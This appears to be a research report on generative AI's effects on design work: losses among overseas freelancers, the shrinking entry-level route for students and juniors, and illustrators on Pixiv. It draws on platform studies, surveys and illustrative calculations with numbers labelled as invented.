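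Independent evidence for gains is also limited. In research by Teutloff and colleagues, job posts for experienced workers barely changed on average, so experts gained relative to beginners mostly because posts for beginners fell, though Chiu and colleagues summarize the research as showing higher demand for skilled workers in jobs that AI complements. An opinion piece on the website of RGD, a Canadian designers' association, describes many mid-level and senior creatives looking for work on LinkedIn, but this is only one person's impression.

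Differences in the kind of work designers do could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose one designer has 500 excellent reviews for $30 logos and another has completed five branding projects at $3,000 each. Both have earned $15,000 with perfect ratings, so a study that uses past earnings and reviews would treat them as equally successful. But clients can now make logos like the first designer's themselves, while the branding designer is more likely to benefit from the growth in large projects. Hui and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether the top freelancers on Upwork are also highly skilled compared with people outside it. A strong record on a platform may mostly show that someone is good at routine creative production.

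Another part of the explanation may be that studies count only the freelancers who stayed. The next table uses invented numbers for two groups of 100 designers.

| | Weak records | Strong records |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per designer before AI | 0.2 a month | 2 a month |
| Designers who close their accounts | 15 | 0 |
| Jobs per remaining designer after AI | 0.2 a month | 1.9 a month |
| Loss that a study of open accounts finds | 0% | 5% |
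| Loss of jobs for the whole group | 15% | 5% |

Weak designers lost three times as large a share of their work as strong designers, but a researcher who looked only at open accounts would conclude that AI hurt strong designers and spared weak ones.

This matters for both main studies because neither team could see closed accounts. Hui and colleagues found 568,647 profiles in April 2023, and Siddiq and Zhang found 201,857 in March 2026. The teams collected profiles in different ways, so the difference does not measure how many people left, but it suggests that a great many could be missing. If those who left mostly had weak records, as on the logo-contest site, both studies understate the losses at the bottom, and top freelancers may not have lost a larger share of their work after all.

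## Whether the losses fall on overseas freelancers

Much of the cheapest design work on freelance platforms comes from countries such as Bangladesh, Pakistan, India and the Philippines. Some writers conclude that these countries bear most of the loss when small clients turn to AI. On this view, a café owner who now makes a flyer with AI would otherwise have paid someone abroad $30, so local designers lose no work. LightCastle Partners' *Shifting the Stack* (2026), an analysis by a Bangladeshi consultancy, argues that Bangladesh built its freelance economy on the digital work easiest for beginners to enter, and that AI now competes for that work. In Pakistan, Geo News' *Will AI steal pay cheques of Pakistan's freelancers?* counts graphic design among the low-tech work that is disappearing.

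AI could also help overseas sellers. A designer in Dhaka whose English used to put clients off can now write a fluent proposal. Clients who see less difference between designers have more reason to choose the cheaper one, and demand in AI-exposed work has shifted towards lower-priced freelancers. Those freelancers are often abroad, since online workers in richer countries charge much higher rates, according to IAB-Forum, the magazine of Germany's Institute for Employment Research.

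Both effects can happen at once. The table uses invented numbers for 100 design jobs.

| | Overseas designers | Local designers | Overseas share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Clients do 30 jobs with AI, 25 of them from overseas designers | 35 | 35 | 50% |
| 10 clients then switch from a local designer to a cheaper one abroad | 45 | 25 | 64% |

Overseas designers lost 25 of the 30 jobs replaced by AI, but their share of the market rose because they lost 25% of their jobs while local designers lost 38%. A study could therefore find that overseas designers gained market share even if most of the jobs lost to AI had been theirs.

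### Who sells design on the platforms

The best-known source on freelancers' locations was the Online Labour Index, from the International Labour Organization and the Oxford Internet Institute. *Where are online workers located?* (Lehdonvirta, 2017) reports that in July 2017, 24% of the workers it observed on Fiverr, Freelancer, Guru and PeoplePerHour were in India, 16% in Bangladesh and 12% in the United States. The project stopped collecting data in summer 2024, according to the Online Labour Observatory's *The Online Labour Index*, so it can't show what has happened since image tools improved.

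The more recent *Global Freelancer Market Report* (2025) covers 9,107 Upwork freelancers with "Top Rated" status. It comes from ENTEEF, a European project that designs online courses for freelancers. Pakistan, India and Bangladesh together account for 59% of the freelancers, and the United States for 8.8%. The table lists the lower-wage countries among the ten largest suppliers, except Egypt.

| Country | Share of top-rated freelancers | What they mainly sell |
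|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 29.1% | A broad mix, led by sales and marketing (26.3%) |
| India | 20.2% | Software and technology (53.3%) |
| Bangladesh | 9.9% | Creative work and sales and marketing (71.7% together) |
| Ukraine | 5.4% | Creative work and software (over 90% together) |
| Philippines | 3.7% | Creative work (53.4%) |
| Nigeria | 2.8% | Creative work (29.2%) |

Creative and multimedia work, which includes more than graphic design, is the largest category overall at 30.7%. Graphic Design and Adobe Photoshop are two of the four skills that appear on more than 1,000 of the profiles.

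A country's share of freelancers is a poor guide to its share of designers. Pakistan has 29% of the freelancers in the sample but at most a quarter of the creative workers. Its largest category is sales and marketing, so creative work can make up at most 26.3% of its freelancers. The Philippines has less than 4% of the freelancers but about 6% of the creative ones. Kenya has 0.4% of the freelancers, and in 2017 Lehdonvirta found that its largest category was writing and translation. AI copywriting therefore probably threatens Kenyan freelancers more than AI logo design does.

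These counts of people don't show how many jobs each person wins. The sample came from Upwork's ranking, so it leaves out newcomers and people with weaker records, who may be the most exposed. Some of the clients are also in lower-wage countries. On Freelancer.com, India and the United States are the most common countries for both employers and workers (Galdin and Silbert, 2025, *Making Talk Cheap*), so a designer in Mumbai may be working for a shop in Delhi rather than an overseas client.

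### What happens when studies separate workers by country

No study has measured AI's effect on graphic design separately by the designer's country, though the data to do so exist. Siddiq and Zhang included each freelancer's country in their model of who gets hired, but they did not report how AI's effects differ between countries.

The nearest result is for translators and web developers. *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) compared freelancers in the United States with those elsewhere on one platform. After ChatGPT's release, translators outside the United States lost about 9% of their jobs, and American translators lost a similar share. Web developers outside the United States gained about 6%, while American ones gained about 16%.

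According to the researchers, a translator's location matters little because clients stop hiring when AI replaces the work. When AI makes workers faster, the gains go to those who can use it well, and American developers probably had better access to ChatGPT. If simple logos resemble translation, a seller in Ohio and one in Dhaka would lose the same proportion of their jobs, and Bangladesh would lose more only because more of its freelancers sell simple logos. But the estimate for American translators is imprecise, and their change in jobs could have been anywhere from 9 points worse to 12 points better than other translators'. The study also used photography to represent design and creative work, so it has no result for graphic designers.

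The best evidence that AI helps overseas sellers comes from a study of Upwork by Cao and Li of the National University of Singapore, which Wong (2025) summarizes in *Levelling the playing field*. The study compares non-native English speakers with native speakers in the 11 months before and after ChatGPT's release. Work declined overall, but non-native speakers lost less, and they won more contracts from clients in rich countries.

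Cao and Li also ran a placebo test. They repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, when there should have been no effect.

| Non-native speakers' gain relative to native speakers | Actual release | Placebo, one year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Earnings per job | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| Total earnings | 5.5% | 3.2% |

Wong describes the placebo effects as significantly weaker than the main estimates, but for the number of jobs the two are almost the same. Non-native speakers were already catching up. Subtracting the placebo effects leaves a gain of about 2 points in total earnings and almost none in jobs, and the researchers warn that their main estimates may overstate AI's effect.

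Native speakers, the comparison group, may also have done worse because of the type of work they sold. Writing and translation was the largest category among American freelancers in 2017, and ChatGPT affected that work most. This would make non-native speakers appear to have gained even if AI had not helped them. Non-native speakers also include freelancers in Germany and Spain, so the result is not specific to lower-wage countries.

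Fluent English may also be worth less once everyone has it. According to Siddiq and Zhang, Galdin and Silbert found that AI reduced the advantage of tailoring a cover letter to the job because it made tailoring easy. A designer who can now write a good proposal competes with thousands of others who can too.

In *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia*, a chapter for the United Nations Development Programme, Natarajan, Barua and colleagues (2025) compared job posts for work that AI does well with posts for work it does less well. Posts for the first kind fell relative to the second, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.265). Counting posts also cannot show what Indian or Indonesian freelancers lost, because a post isn't tied to a worker's country until the client hires someone.

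National statistics are even less helpful. Pakistan's IT exports grew 20% to $2.24 billion in the first half of its 2026 fiscal year, according to Geo News' *AI is coming for Pakistan's freelancers*. That total covers much more than freelance design, so it could keep growing even if logo sellers lost most of their income. Bangladesh has no system for tracking freelancers' earnings, so LightCastle Partners rely on global studies. LightCastle list logo design first among the categories declining most sharply, right after citing Ramp's spending data, but those data cannot separate design from other freelance work.

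### Bangladeshi designers who use AI

In *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Each had completed at least three paid projects and earned more than $300. Of the 11 who worked in design and media, ten used AI in their work, seven said it was replacing freelance work, and six reported both. These interviews can't measure how common such experiences are among overseas designers.

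Across all sectors, 16 of the 30 freelancers said AI was replacing work, and 11 of those 16 thought it was happening mainly to other people. Those 11 named beginners, people who don't update their skills, simple tasks such as banners, or another sector. One web developer said AI had been very bad for graphic design and content writing, but that web work was still in demand. Because most of the 16 were describing other people's losses, their accounts are better evidence of what they believe than of who lost work.

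A 24-year-old student who had left graphic design for academic writing said his community of freelancers had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, and that people now charge $1 to $3. That is a fall of 40% to 80%, but it is one person's recollection of an informal rule. He blamed new, inexperienced freelancers first, then template sites such as Canva, and AI. Only three of the 30 participants described price pressure directly, and one of them was in design and media.

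Clients also cite AI when they negotiate. A freelancer who does search engine optimization and social media marketing said that when she asks why an offer is low, clients answer, "I can do this with AI, too." This is the bargaining effect described earlier, in which AI lowers a fee without doing the work. Hasan heard only from freelancers, so it isn't clear whether these clients would have used AI or had always meant to pay less.

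Some clients still hire a designer after using AI. One graphic designer said that many clients now send her an AI-generated idea as the brief, which she then redoes. She keeps the job, but she might once have charged for the concept too.

Hasan calls this pattern the "adoption bind". Freelancers adopt AI to avoid being replaced by it, but the price of their work falls when competitors and clients use the same tools. The next table shows how this could work for a logo seller. The $5 and $2 prices come from the student's account, and the other numbers are invented.

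| | Price | Logos a month | Hours per logo | Monthly income | Income per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | $5 | 40 | 2 | $200 | $2.50 |
| Only this seller uses AI | $5 | 60 | 0.5 | $300 | $10 |
| Every seller uses AI | $2 | 40 | 0.5 | $80 | $4 |
| Every seller but this one uses AI | $2 | 40 | 2 | $80 | $1 |

The seller does better by using AI, whatever the other sellers do. But when everyone uses it, monthly income falls by 60%, even though income per hour rises. Researchers who measured only the time per logo would conclude that AI had made the seller four times as productive.

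The seller could get back to $200 by selling 100 logos a month, which would take only 50 hours to make. But for every seller to do this, clients would have to buy 150% more logos in total, which is unlikely because most businesses buy a logo only once.

Hasan presents the bind as a proposition to test. No participant said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices, and the interviews cannot show that faster work caused the lower prices. A language model first coded the answers, and Hasan checked its coding without a second human coder. He suggests testing the idea with platform data by tracking the price offered for the same type of task over time.

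### Serbia and Kenya

*Serbian Freelancers on Upwork in the Age of AI* (Vukmirović, 2026) surveyed 62 people in March and April 2026, about a sixth of them designers. Just over half said AI had reduced demand in their field, and 48% found it harder to maintain their prices. One interviewee said photo retouching, a long-running service, had disappeared almost overnight.

The survey's chart shows that 24.2% of respondents had personally lost a job to AI, which would be 15 people, but the figure in its conclusions is 6.4%, or four people. Actual losses are probably higher, because the survey mostly reached successful freelancers, 87% of whom had a perfect job success score. Respondents also had problems other than AI, with about 61% complaining of fees and the same share of an oversaturated market.

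Figures from Gigmetar, a project that counts platform workers in Southeast Europe, suggest how competition can intensify. The 2026 edition of its *Gig Workers in the Region* reports that the number of freelancers on Upwork rose 14.2% in six months, while the share actively working fell from 34.9% to 28.4%. Those figures imply that the number with work fell by about 7%, from roughly 16,000 to just under 15,000.

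Gigmetar suggests that AI is one cause, along with national labour markets and global competition. Creative work still grew, though more slowly than any other category. Freelancers' requested rates also rose 4.4%, which does not fit a general fall in prices, although freelancers may ask for more than clients pay. These are totals for all occupations, and changes in how platforms display profiles can affect the counts.

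Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi, Kenya, and interviewed 20 of them. He estimated AI's effects on writing, virtual assistance, transcription, and web and software development, but not graphic design, so the study is useful here mainly for its findings on competition and unpaid work.

Latif scores each type of work for disruption (how much AI changes the way people do it) and vulnerability (how much that change threatens their income). Disruption was high in all four types, but vulnerability was lower, partly because freelancers spend many hours on unpaid tasks that AI can also shorten. A freelancer might spend 20 hours a week on paid work and 10 on unpaid work such as writing proposals. If AI halves the unpaid hours, the freelancer earns the same in 25 hours instead of 30, so pay could fall by a sixth without lowering earnings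 per hour.

That gain may not last, because every other freelancer can also send proposals faster. Nairobi freelancers told Latif that competition was intensifying. One of Vukmirović's interviewees, who also hires people on Upwork, was "flooded with meaningless applications, probably AI-generated." If each job attracts twice as many proposals, a freelancer has to send about twice as many to win the same amount of work, which uses up the five hours saved.

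### How many of the lost jobs were overseas

Diversion shares would settle how much of the lost work came from overseas, but nobody has measured them for design. A rough calculation shows what the claim would require:

overseas share of lost jobs = share that platforms would have supplied × overseas share of those platform jobs

The seven lower-wage countries among ENTEEF's ten largest suppliers account for 72.5% of top-rated freelancers, and some of the remaining countries also have low wages. Assuming, then, that overseas freelancers would have done three-quarters of the lost platform jobs, they would account for most of the lost design jobs only if more than two-thirds of those jobs would have gone through platforms. If 40% would have, the overseas share would be 30%, and students, local freelancers and other sellers outside the platforms would have lost the rest.

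Overseas freelancers may do more than three-quarters of the cheapest platform jobs. If they would have done 90% of the lost platform jobs, platforms would need to have supplied about 56% of all the lost jobs for half the losses to fall overseas. Overseas designers also find clients elsewhere. Two-thirds of the Serbian freelancers look for work through LinkedIn, and Natarajan and colleagues found that Indian freelancers often rely on word of mouth. Any jobs they lose outside the platforms would raise the overseas share of the losses.

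Overseas freelancers probably lost most of the design jobs that disappeared from platforms, because they do most of the work there and the losses in other fields fell mainly on small jobs. It is still unknown whether they lost most of the design jobs that AI replaced overall, because nobody knows how many of those clients would have used a platform.

Some overseas freelancers are also students or early in their careers. In Hasan's sample, 25 of the 30 freelancers were students. That share may be unusually high because he recruited through personal networks and Facebook groups, but the freelancers Natarajan and colleagues interviewed in India and Indonesia were also all between 20 and 30. If researchers asked café owners whether they would otherwise have hired "a student" or "an overseas freelancer", a student in Dhaka would be counted only as an overseas freelancer, which would understate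 students' losses. It would be better to ask about the designer's country and career stage separately, although many clients on platforms would not know whether a seller was a student.

### Why a small fee can be a large loss

Losing the same fee can matter far more to an overseas designer than to a local one. According to LightCastle Partners, Bangladesh has about 650,000 registered freelancers, who together earn about $500 million a year, an average of $769 each. A $30 flyer fee is about 4% of that average. The same share of the median American graphic designer's salary would be about $2,450.

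The average probably understates what serious freelancers earn, since many registered freelancers may do little or no work. If only a third were active, the active ones would average about $2,300 a year, and the flyer would be 1.3% of that, still equivalent to about $820 for the American designer. The money may be only a side income for students, but 18 of Hasan's 30 participants supported their families fully or in part.

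Local clients may not make up for the loss. An Indonesian freelancer told Natarajan and colleagues that a foreign client might pay $600 to $900 for a task that would bring $200 to $300 from a domestic one. At those rates, a designer who replaced every foreign client with a local one would lose about two-thirds of their income for the same work.

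## Whether the losses fall on students and beginners

A design student's first paid jobs are usually local and informal, such as posters for a campus society or a logo for a relative's shop. An internship and then a junior studio post may follow. The early jobs pay little, but they fill the portfolio that later gets the student hired. There is far more evidence about the salaried studio posts than about the informal jobs.

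### Work that beginners used to be paid for

| Work | Who probably does it now | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Posters and social media posts for a campus society | A member of the society, with AI or a template | Inference from small budgets and low stakes |
| Logo or flyer for a local shop | The owner, with AI or a template | Inference from platform studies and tests of AI on logos |
| Posts and product copy for a small firm | A colleague who is neither a writer nor a designer | ChatGPT data on people doing tasks outside their occupation |
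| Retouching, cropping and banner variants in a studio | A more experienced designer using AI | Accounts from designers and employers |
| Internships | Still interns, but in fewer places | Accounts from students and teachers |

The entries for posters and logos are inferences because this work leaves few records. When a society's treasurer pays a student in cash or concert tickets, the job doesn't appear on a platform or payroll.

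The café example suggests that pay might fall more than the number of jobs. The student's flyer was worth $125 to the owner, or $100 after subtracting $25 for the hour spent on the briefing. Before AI, the owner could get a net benefit of $60 from the overseas freelancer, so the student could charge just under $40. The owner can now get $79 from using AI, so the student can charge just under $21. A student who mainly wants something for the portfolio might accept that.

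Studio work is better documented. It's Nice That's *Welcome to the entry-level void* (2025) lists retouching, cropping, copy variants and banners as former junior tasks that now take a single prompt. This overstates what AI can do, because AI agents often deliver inconsistent or unusable files. Someone still has to check the banners, but a senior designer can do that faster than they can brief a junior.

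The same article quotes Dev Makker, a 2025 graduate of Parsons School of Design, who guessed that a single-digit percentage of his classmates had internships. Kelin Carolyn Zhang, who taught at Rhode Island School of Design, said her students were seeking unpaid ones. Paid work could also decline without a fall in the number of internships. Augustinas Paukšte, who co-founded a design studio, suggests in Creative Bloq's *Where have all the junior designers gone?* that some companies now use interns in place of junior staff and never promote them.

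### Advertised junior posts

Creative Bloq's *7 ways for junior designers to get good* cites a count of 100 design job listings, of which only 13 were entry-level. Even if these were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. Without a similar count from 2019 or 2022, the count also can't show whether the share has fallen.

The share of British advertising agencies that had employed graduate trainees fell from 56% to 43.4%, according to figures from the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising, the agencies' trade body, reported in *Are junior creative roles really disappearing?* (Bowler, 2026). But this measure counts agencies that took any trainees, so the number of trainees could have fallen by a larger or smaller proportion, and many trainees are not designers.

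Some "entry-level" listings are not open to beginners. Paukšte describes a growing number that call for two or three years' experience. Amy Weatherlake, a director at an Australian media agency, complains in *AI won't replace junior talent* about listings that call for years of experience with tools that have barely existed that long.

Executives give AI as a reason for hiring fewer beginners. In *Where have all the entry-level creative jobs gone?*, the British careers organization Creative Lives in Progress cites a poll of more than 850 business leaders in which two in five companies had cut entry-level roles because of AI efficiencies. These leaders were not all from creative firms, and a company that is cutting costs may prefer to credit AI than to admit that business is slow. In *What emerging creatives should know about 2026*, the organization's co-founder Alex Bec (2025) also sees fewer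 openings for newcomers, but dates the change to the years since Covid and admits to having no perfect dataset.

The evidence on freelance beginners is also mixed. Teutloff and colleagues found that job posts shifted away from novices in work that AI complements, such as web design, but not in writing and translation.

### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from the payroll company ADP. In the August 2026 revision of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They divide occupations into five groups ranked by AI exposure.

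Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% after November 2022 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A little under half of that gap is missed growth, and the rest is a fall in employment. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

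The 16% figure in the previous version came from a regression that controls for shocks to each firm. By the simpler measure used now, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by about four percentage points in a year.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Young workers left or lost their jobs less often than before, and that drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. If the same is true in design, students who have not yet found a job lose more than juniors who already have one.

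The study probably includes some graphic designers, since it covers full-time employees in more than 700 occupations, but its main text gives no separate result for them. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the figures every month, charts only software developers, customer service representatives, stock clerks and home health aides. The study's sample contains no freelancers and few firms with fewer than ten employees, so it leaves out most small studios.

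The main exposure scores also concern language models, so they may be inaccurate for an image-heavy trade. However, the researchers repeated the analysis with five other measures, including one for image generation, and found that young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell by 10% to 13%. Designers' employment may well have fallen too, but the study does not show by how much.

### Objections to the payroll study

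Education is the most serious complication. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and young graduates could be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for each occupation's share of graduates, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18% to 9% and is only borderline significant. In a second sample, it falls from 19% to 6% and could be due to chance. They argue that this adjustment might remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge taught in courses. Either explanation is possible, so the range of estimates is more informative than any single number.

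The decline also began before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to those in the least exposed, but they have lost about 30 since mid-2020. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain. The other 17 came after November 2022, so a return to normal probably doesn't explain the whole fall. According to the dashboard's notes, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024 under the broadest controls, and earlier declines probably had other causes.

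Other American data show a similar pattern but disagree about its size:

| Source | Estimated relative change for the youngest workers |
|---|---|
| ADP payrolls, 2022 to 2024 | −13% |
| American Community Survey, 2022 to 2024 | −2%, could be chance |
| Current Population Survey, 2022 to 2025–26 | −12% |
| Census Bureau workforce records | −14% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues made the first two estimates, which compare the most and least exposed occupations. The other two come from *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares workers in their early twenties with older workers. The workforce records sort people by industry instead of occupation. The two sources that differ most, ADP and the American Community Survey, give similar figures for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. Design firms and advertising agencies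 belong to that sector, so these larger figures may be more relevant to designers than the national average.

Fairlie and Wu (2026) give the most optimistic answer in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in June, July and August 2026, whether compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. A broader rate that included people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed was nearly two points higher, but it did not rise significantly either.

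Unemployment can stay flat while a profession closes its doors. The table uses invented numbers for 100 design graduates.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Working as designers | 50 | 35 |
| Working in other jobs | 44 | 59 |
| Unemployed | 6 | 6 |

Design has lost 30% of its new entrants, and the unemployment rate is still 6%. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found a similar pattern across exposed occupations, in that fewer young people without jobs entered them, but unemployment did not rise among those already in them. However, their estimate for entrants from all sources was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

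### What employers say

The fullest account from creative employers is the *AI & Creativity Report 2026* from D&AD (2026), a non-profit that runs international design and advertising awards. It draws on interviews with 197 creative leaders in 30 countries and an analysis of more than 10,000 award entries. It concludes that entry-level jobs are disappearing while AI takes over the repetitive tasks that remain, and that beginners are losing their training as a result ("The work was the training").

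That conclusion rests on the interviews. The award entries show how often agencies used AI (they declared it in 27.6% of entries, more than double the share a year earlier), but not whom they hired. Creative leaders know their own teams well, but interviews with 197 of them can't establish how many junior jobs there are. D&AD runs a programme for new talent, and the image company Shutterstock sponsored the report through its studio business.

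According to D&AD, 70% of agencies have not changed what they charge, and the benefit of faster work has gone to clients. That makes sense if agencies bill by the hour. Suppose a junior billed at $80 an hour used to spend ten hours on a set of banners and now needs two. The client's bill drops from $800 to $160, and the agency loses the income that paid for the junior.

A second D&AD survey, published in November 2026, asked 3,444 students and recent graduates about starting a career. About 43% said the role they had trained for only partly existed in the form they expected, and 65% thought the industry had become harder to enter, according to More About Advertising's *Creative roles change in the time It takes students to prepare* (2026). Their most common barriers were a lack of contacts (54%) and a lack of experience (52%). D&AD surveyed only 45 employers, of whom 64% (about 29) said AI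 had significantly changed junior roles in their workplace.

Junior roles can change without becoming fewer. Most interviewees in AdNews' *Agencies react to 1% entry-level hiring*, an Australian trade article, distinguished between how many juniors agencies hire and what those juniors do. One of them, Povee, said that juniors were moving from supporting execution to analysis and collaboration. Students may find these skills harder to offer than neat retouching, since judging layouts usually takes some experience of making them.

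Some employers still value beginners. Paukšte spoke to studio owners who thought hiring new graduates had transformed their teams, and to a creative lead at Mazda Design Europe who said beginners had made the studio more dynamic. EMARKETER, a market research firm, sees a commercial benefit in hiring young staff, who understand new platforms and the young customers brands want to reach. These are good reasons to hire a few juniors, but not as many as an agency needed when each campaign involved a week of resizing.

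### Who pays for a beginner's training

Studios used to train juniors almost for free, because the juniors' routine work covered most of their wages. May (2026), in *D&AD has a stark message for creatives*, quotes the D&AD report's point that layouts, first drafts and mockups "built something" in the people who made them. For example, a junior who adapts one poster to twelve sizes learns what happens to a headline when the space halves, and the senior designer who corrects the work explains why.

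AI makes that arrangement more expensive for the studio. The next table, which also uses invented numbers, shows a studio that hires a junior designer for a year. Once trained, the designer is worth $50,000 to whichever studio employs them next, and has a 30% chance of staying at the studio that trained them.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wage and supervision | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Value of the junior's routine work | $45,000 | $30,000 |
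| Net cost of the year | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Average later benefit to this studio | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Later benefit to all studios | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| This studio's gain | $10,000 | −$5,000 |
| All studios' gain | $45,000 | $30,000 |

With AI, the studio saves $5,000 by not hiring, although studios as a group would gain $30,000 if it hired. If every studio does the same, they will all look for experienced designers a few years later and find too few. *What the decline of entry-level opportunities means for employers* (2026), an article by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that British employers in general already complain of skills shortages while first jobs become scarcer.

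Small changes to the numbers would restore the incentive to hire. Training pays for itself if the studio can raise its chance of keeping the designer above 40%, if the junior uses AI well enough to do more than $35,000 of useful work, or if the junior accepts a wage more than $5,000 lower. An unpaid internship is the extreme case of a lower wage, and mostly suits students whose families can support them.

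The shortage would also not occur if AI replaced experienced designers as well as beginners. If the later benefit to all studios fell below $20,000, training the junior would not be worthwhile for anyone. Beginners would still lose their route into the trade, but studios would have no reason to regret not training them.

### From making to checking

Freelancers have no employer to train them, so they depend even more on paid work to learn. *From Producing to Validating* describes clients who generate a draft themselves and then pay a freelancer to correct it, for less than they used to pay for original work. Translators experienced this earlier, when agencies began paying them a discounted rate to correct machine translations. Correcting a fluent but wrong sentence can take more care than translating it from scratch.

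The paper predicts that correction work will also shrink as AI makes fewer mistakes, leaving freelancers out of practice in their old craft and without a new one. But it is a position paper that draws on interviews its author has not yet published. It covers only translation and software, so it is at most an analogy for design.

Some designers report the same change. In May (2026), in *Design roles are changing*, an anonymous creative describes work that arrives half-made and needs its type and spacing tidied. They worry about getting slower at coming up with ideas but say the money is mostly fine, which does not fit the prediction of lower pay.

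An experienced designer can rely on skills learned earlier, but a beginner has to learn them while checking AI drafts. In the clinic project, the designer rejected a logo because its fine lines would disappear at letterhead size. Someone who has never sent a logo to a printer might approve it. But a beginner who reviews fifty AI drafts a week with a good teacher would see more mistakes than one who spends the week making two layouts. D&AD recommends something like this, with junior roles built around critique and cultural awareness.

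### Whether beginners could learn faster with AI

Many students already use AI as a tutor. It's Nice That reports that one of Zhang's students had three Claude subscriptions because each kept reaching its usage limit, and that several called her AI course the most practical class they had taken. But the experiments in which the least skilled workers gained the most from AI measured how well people performed while using it, and a beginner can produce better flyers with AI without becoming a better designer.

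The history of desktop publishing gives some reason for optimism. It eliminated the jobs of paste-up artists and platemakers in the 1980s, and studios then needed people who understood both the old craft and the new software. However, the recovery took time, and the new jobs did not necessarily go to the people who had lost the old ones.

The worry about beginners would be weaker if designers who started after 2022 reached mid-level posts as quickly as earlier ones, or could judge and repair a layout equally well without AI. It would also be weaker if the number of paid junior posts held steady, even if the work in them had changed. Students who graduated in 2023, the first full class after image generators arrived, have worked for at most three and a half years, so it is still early to compare their careers with those of older designers.

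## Illustrators and photographers who sell finished images

Many illustrators and photographers make pictures at their own expense, before anyone has ordered them, and hope that people will license them or pay to see more. A photographer may upload a picture of a tennis ball to a stock library and earn royalties on it for years.

AI can hurt illustrators and photographers who sell finished images in two ways. A buyer may choose an AI image over one of theirs. A buyer who would have preferred their image may also never find it, because the search results now include hundreds of AI images. Economists call this second problem congestion, and it hardly affects a designer who already has a commission.

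*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a stock site where every image costs the same and the seller receives 33% of the price. If a subscriber pays $30 a month to use ten images, each image earns its seller about $1 a month. Sellers don't negotiate prices, so they lose income by selling fewer images rather than by accepting lower fees.

### Fan art on Pixiv

Pixiv is a Japanese site where people post anime- and manga-style illustrations and comics, many of them about characters from existing games and series. Viewing is free. Illustrators earn money from viewers who pay a monthly subscription for extra work, from paid requests and from book sales.

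On 3 October 2022, the American company Anlatan added an image generator to its writing service, NovelAI. It drew anime characters unusually well and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, AI images made up about 22% of new illustration posts on Pixiv but only 4% of new comic posts. The generator could not keep a character's hair and clothes the same from panel to panel, as comics require.

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) used this gap for a difference-in-differences estimate in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* They compared uploads from April 2021 to March 2023 by 674,668 illustrators and 59,887 comic artists, all of whom had posted before the launch. The two groups' uploads had moved together before October 2022.

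| Illustrators | Change in monthly uploads, relative to comic artists |
|---|---|
| All | −10.1% |
| All, counting only images made without AI | −11.3% |
| Commercial (most of their posts link to a shop or paid subscription) | −14.3% |
| Most productive 1% | About −15% |
| Least productive half | +7% |

After the launch, commercial illustrators' uploads rose about 6% relative to other illustrators', so illustrators who sell their work did not cut back more than hobbyists did. Commercial comic artists' uploads rose about 12% relative to other comic artists'. We can attribute the smaller increase among commercial illustrators to AI only if the two increases would otherwise have been equal.

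The average also leaves out the people AI may have discouraged most. Kim and colleagues count each creator only from their first post in the data to their last, so an illustrator who stopped posting for good in October 2022 drops out of the data instead of counting as zero uploads. But studies that look only at popular artists probably exaggerate the average effect. Kim and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 21% to 38% for such artists.

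Bookmarks, which viewers use to save pictures to a personal collection, are the closest measure of earning power, as uploads do not measure income. New bookmarks per illustration fell by between 28.5% and 32.4% relative to comics. This comparison is less reliable than the one for uploads, because bookmarks for the two groups had already diverged in the two months before the launch. A very large comics fair in August 2022 may explain some of that divergence. Viewers tired of AI illustrations might also have moved to comics, which would make the relative fall larger than illustrators' actual loss.

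Fans bookmarked AI illustrations too, about 63 times a month each in the first three months after posting, compared with about 75 for human illustrations. Most people posting AI images were newcomers, who uploaded about 15 pictures a month, ten times as many as established illustrators. Fewer than 0.5% of established illustrators switched mainly to AI.

### Moving away from flooded subjects

AI images were much more common for some subjects than for others. For each subject, such as Pokémon or the game Genshin Impact, Kim and colleagues divided the number of AI illustrations newcomers posted per month after the launch by the number of illustrations posted per month before it. A score of 0.5 means newcomers posted one AI illustration for every two illustrations that people used to post.

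Judging by the fitted line, illustrators whose main subject scored 0.5 cut their uploads by about 7% more than those whose subject scored zero, and their bookmarks per picture fell by about 45% more. The link with bookmarks is strong, but the link with uploads could be due to chance (p = 0.075). Illustrators in the subjects that AI flooded therefore lost a lot of attention but may have kept posting nearly as much.

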